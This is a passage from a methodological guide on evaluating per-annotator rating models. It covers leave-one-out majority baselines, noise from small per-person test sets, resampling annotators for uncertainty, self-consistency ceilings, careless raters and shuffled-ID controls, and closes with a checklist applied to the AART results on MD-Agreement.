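A majority vote that includes an annotator's own rating matches that rating too often, especially with small panels. Suppose that annotators rate by flipping coins, so nobody can predict them better than 50% of the time. With three raters, Dev is in the minority only if both of the others disagree with him, which happens a quarter of the time. He therefore matches the majority 75% of the time. For an odd number of ratings *k*, the probability of a match is

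$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2^k}\binom{k-1}{(k-1)/2}$$

| Ratings per item | Match with a majority that includes the annotator | Match with the majority of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 50% |
| 5 | 69% | 50% |
| 11 | 62% | 50% |
| 103 | 54% | 50% |

As before, the correction is to leave the annotator's own rating out of the majority and count a tie as half a match. The same correction applies when a team groups annotators by how often they agree with the majority. Otherwise, someone whose items had three raters will look more conformist than someone whose items had eleven.

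Leaving an annotator's own rating out of the majority vote doesn't make the comparison fair if the team has already used that rating to choose the items. Suppose the team looks only at items that split five raters 3–2. For each of the three raters in the majority, the other four are tied 2–2. For each of the two in the minority, the other four are 3–1 against them. With ties broken at random, the leave-one-out baseline scores 30% on these items, even if all the ratings are coin flips. A per-annotator model that guesses at random would score 50% and appear 20 points better. To avoid this bias, the team can select disputed items separately for each annotator, using only the disagreement among the other raters.

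Researchers in other fields estimate how well a model could do by using votes with and without the person's own rating. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026), a study of how similar people find pairs of faces, uses the average that includes a participant's own judgements as an upper bound on performance and the average without them as a lower bound. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) uses the leave-one-out figure as the level of a typical human rater. Both bounds apply to models that make the same prediction for everyone. A per-annotator model can legitimately beat them, because it uses information about Dev that isn't in the other raters' votes.

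### Too few test ratings per person

The average MD-Agreement annotator has 66 ratings, of which about seven end up in a 10% test set. If the model's true accuracy for that person is 0.75, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{7}} \approx 0.16$$

An observed accuracy of 0.57 or 0.86 would not be unusual. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes 75 test ratings, which is more than the average annotator has in total.

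Averages over hundreds of people are much more stable, but rankings of people remain unreliable. If the model's true accuracy were 0.75 for everyone and each person had seven test ratings, its measured accuracy on the lowest-scoring tenth of annotators would still average only about 0.45 by chance.

This probably affects van der Meer and colleagues' finding that, on Measuring Hate Speech, every method had an average F1 of zero for the worst-predicted tenth of annotators. They attribute this to disagreement, because these annotators' ratings never match the model's most likely label. But their version of the data has about 19 ratings per annotator, so a 10% test set contains about two for each person. A model that is right 60% of the time would get both wrong for 16% of annotators, so more than a tenth would score zero even if none of them were unusual.

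A team can avoid this problem by forming the groups from training ratings. If it identifies the tenth of annotators who disagree most in the training data and then tests the model on them, chance variation in the test ratings can't affect who is in the group.

### Comparing models on the same ratings

Two models usually get many of the same ratings right and wrong, so only the ratings where exactly one model is right show which is better. Suppose that among 4,000 test ratings, only the full model is right on 230 and only the text-only model is right on 170, a gain of 60 ratings, or 1.5 percentage points. If the two accuracies are treated as coming from separate tests, the standard error is about 1.0 point, and the gain could easily be luck. A paired comparison uses the 400 ratings where exactly one model is right, which gives a standard error of √400 / 4,000, or 0.5 points, and makes the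 same gain fairly convincing.

Even 0.5 is too optimistic because it treats the 4,000 ratings as independent. If the model has learned one prolific annotator's habits well, hundreds of ratings improve together. The remedy is to resample people:

1. Draw annotators at random with replacement, until there are as many as in the test set.
2. Take all the test ratings of each person drawn, counting them twice if the person was drawn twice.
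3. Compute the gain of the full model over the text-only model.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the gains.

Resampling people makes a large difference to pooled scores on MD-Agreement. A few people supplied so many of the ratings that its 819 annotators provide about as much information on how people vary as 142 equally active ones would. If many people rated the same items, the team should resample items as well.

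Lowmanstone and colleagues took similar precautions at a larger scale. Their standard errors account for correlated errors on the same annotator, and they resampled the 16 families of related datasets 10,000 times. But they ran each algorithm only once per dataset, so differences between training runs still add noise to the results.

Dropping annotators with few ratings may reduce the noise, but it changes what the test measures. In the hypothetical split of MD-Agreement described earlier, a minimum of 100 ratings would keep three quarters of the ratings but only a tenth of the people, so the result would show only whether the model works for very active annotators. Small test sets can also exclude people unintentionally. With a 5% test set, an annotator with ten ratings has at most a 40% chance of having any of them tested. The team should keep everyone, combine the annotators with few ratings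 into one group, and accept a wide interval for that group.

### How consistently people rate

Annotators' own inconsistency limits how well any model can predict their ratings, but researchers rarely measure it by asking people to rate the same items again. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, found only 56 papers reporting such a check among the more than 80,000 in the main archive of language-processing research.

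Abercrombie and colleagues also had 16 US crowd workers rate 50 MD-Agreement tweets for offensiveness twice, two weeks apart. Workers repeated their own answer 74.4% of the time, while two different workers agreed 68.3% of the time. An earlier hate speech study cited in their paper found 74.5% self-agreement over a similar interval.

The original annotators had disagreed about the tweets in the 16-person test, so these figures are probably low for ordinary posts. In *Retweet communities reveal the main sources of hate speech* (2021), experienced annotators sorted tweets into four classes of speech. They matched their own earlier answer in 88% of 5,981 repeats, while different annotators agreed with each other 79% of the time. *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021) reports 86% to 91% consistency on toxic text, but those figures come from a team of five and measure whether each person labeled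 similar posts alike.

A self-agreement of 74.4% on a yes-or-no question puts the ceiling on a model's accuracy somewhere between 74% and 85%, depending on how the annotator's inconsistency is spread across comments. Suppose Dev has an 85% chance of giving his usual answer to any comment. Two of his answers to the same comment match 74.5% of the time, because both have to be usual or both unusual, but a model that always predicts his usual answer is right 85% of the time. If Dev is instead certain about half of the comments and flips a coin on the rest, his self-agreement and the best possible accuracy are both 75%.

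By the same reasoning, the 68.3% agreement between people implies a ceiling between 68% and 80% for a text-only model on these tweets. If the inconsistency follows a similar pattern in both cases, even a perfect per-annotator model would beat a perfect text-only model by only about five or six points. Sixteen people and 50 tweets are too few for a precise estimate, but a reported gain of 15 points on such tweets should be checked carefully.

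*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) gives a rule for comparing a classifier's score with the ceiling. It estimates the ceiling from one half of each item's annotators and scores the classifier on the other half, so that the same noise doesn't affect both figures. Under this rule, a score clearly above the ceiling is a sign of leaked test ratings, a ceiling set too low or mismatched procedures. A team with repeat ratings can apply the same rule to a per-annotator model.

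Twenty repeats from each of 80 annotators would be enough to estimate average self-agreement to within about two points. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) notes that there is no agreed interval between the two rounds. If the interval is too short, people may remember their answers, and two studies that Abercrombie and colleagues cite found that consistency fell as the interval grew. After a long interval, people may answer differently because their views have changed. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) had people label techniques of social influence before and after a large annotation task. Their average self-agreement was only 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, and some answers may have changed because of what the annotators learned in between.

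### Dissent and carelessness

Abercrombie and colleagues propose combining self-agreement with agreement between people to separate unusual views from inattention. If people disagree with one another but stay consistent with themselves, the disagreement probably reflects their views. If they are also inconsistent with themselves, the item may be ambiguous or the rating careless.

To confirm this, two researchers labeled the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but the labels had no significant relationship with either kind of agreement. The researchers also agreed poorly with each other, so poor labels may explain this result. Until there is better evidence, using this scheme to classify single items is hard to justify. Using it on annotators, together with response times and the clear comments described earlier, is more defensible.

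Careless annotators can make a per-annotator model look better than it is. Those who click at random lower every model's score, but those who give every item the same label are easy for a per-annotator model to predict. Aroyo and colleagues removed raters of this kind from DICES-350, but the unfiltered copy still includes them. Suppose ten of its 123 raters gave every conversation the same label, and a text-only model predicted 60% of their ratings correctly. An offset model could predict nearly all of those ratings. This would raise its average accuracy across all 123 raters more than three points above the text-only model's, without it learning anything about anyone's opinions of the conversations.

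The team should therefore report the gain with and without the annotators who fail its checks. If the gain disappears when those annotators are excluded, the model has mostly learned to identify annotators who weren't reading what they rated.

### Shuffling the annotator IDs

A final control tests whether the model has learned anything about people. The team takes the five ratings of comment 1, three "harmful" and two "not harmful", and reassigns them at random among Ana, Ben, Carla, Dev and Emil. It does the same for every training item, retrains the model and tests it on the real ratings. The shuffling removes the link between people and their ratings but keeps the texts, the split on each item and the number of ratings per person the same.

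If the model retrained on the shuffled data does as well as the original, the original hasn't learned how individual annotators rate. If its score drops to the text-only model's level, the original's gain came from differences between annotators. A score in between suggests that the IDs also carry information about which items people rated. For example, someone who rated mostly violent threads will still have many "harmful" ratings after the shuffle.

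*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* applies this kind of shuffle to the explanations that annotators wrote for their labels. On one dataset, differences between annotators accounted for an average of 3.9% of the variation in features of the explanations, compared with 0.6% after shuffling. The *p*-value of 0.0002 implies that none of the 5,000 shuffles reached the real figure. Retraining a text model 5,000 times is impractical, but 19 shuffles are enough for a basic test, because the real model would beat all 19 only one time in 20 if the IDs carried no information.

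When an item has only a few ratings, a random shuffle can easily give annotators their own ratings back. With three ratings per item, each annotator gets their own back a third of the time, so about a third of Dev's severity remains after the shuffle. The team can prevent this by using only shuffles in which nobody keeps their own rating. Items with a single rating can't be shuffled this way, so the team should leave them out of both versions of the training data.

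Swapping the IDs only at test time takes less compute because it requires no retraining. If the model predicts Dev's ratings just as accurately with Ana's ID, it either doesn't use the ID or has learned nothing useful from it.

### A checklist for published claims

The checklist below works for any paper that claims to predict individual annotators. The right-hand column applies it to Mokhberian and colleagues' claim that AART predicts individual annotators better than a majority-label model. They base this claim on annotator-level F1 on MD-Agreement, where AART scores 69.7 and the majority-label model scores 66.8.

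| Question | AART on MD-Agreement |
|---|---|
| Does the split match the intended use? | Yes for known annotators, no for new ones |
| Are all ratings of test items out of the training data? | Unclear. After the split, the researchers moved items from annotators who were missing from the training data into it. If only those people's ratings moved, some test tweets leaked. |
| Is there a text-only model? | No |
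| Is there an offset-only model? | No, but AART itself seems to act as an offset |
| Did every model get the same tuning? | Not quite. All used the same encoder and stopping rule, but AART also had up to nine combinations of settings to choose from. |
| Do the scores measure individual ratings? | Yes, both pooled and by annotator |
| Are there results for sparse annotators and dissenters? | Partly. The paper gives the gap between each group and everyone else, but not the groups' own accuracy. |
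| Does agreement with the majority leave out the person's own vote? | No, but with five ratings per tweet this inflates everyone's agreement in a similar way |
| Does the uncertainty cover the choice of annotators? | No. The scores varied by 0.7 and 1.1 points over ten random splits of the same people. |
| Does the test compare gains with a self-consistency ceiling? | No |
| Does it separate dissent from carelessness? | No, as the paper acknowledges |
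| Is there a shuffled-ID control? | No |

The 2.9-point lead is large compared with the variation between splits, so AART probably beats the majority-label model on this dataset, but the reason is less certain. Training on unmerged ratings might account for part of the lead, though probably not all, since Sarumi and colleagues' user-token model beat a text-only model by nearly five points on MD-Agreement. Some of the rest could come from annotators who gave almost every tweet the same label. A text-only baseline and a run without those annotators would show how much of the lead comes from predicting people's views.
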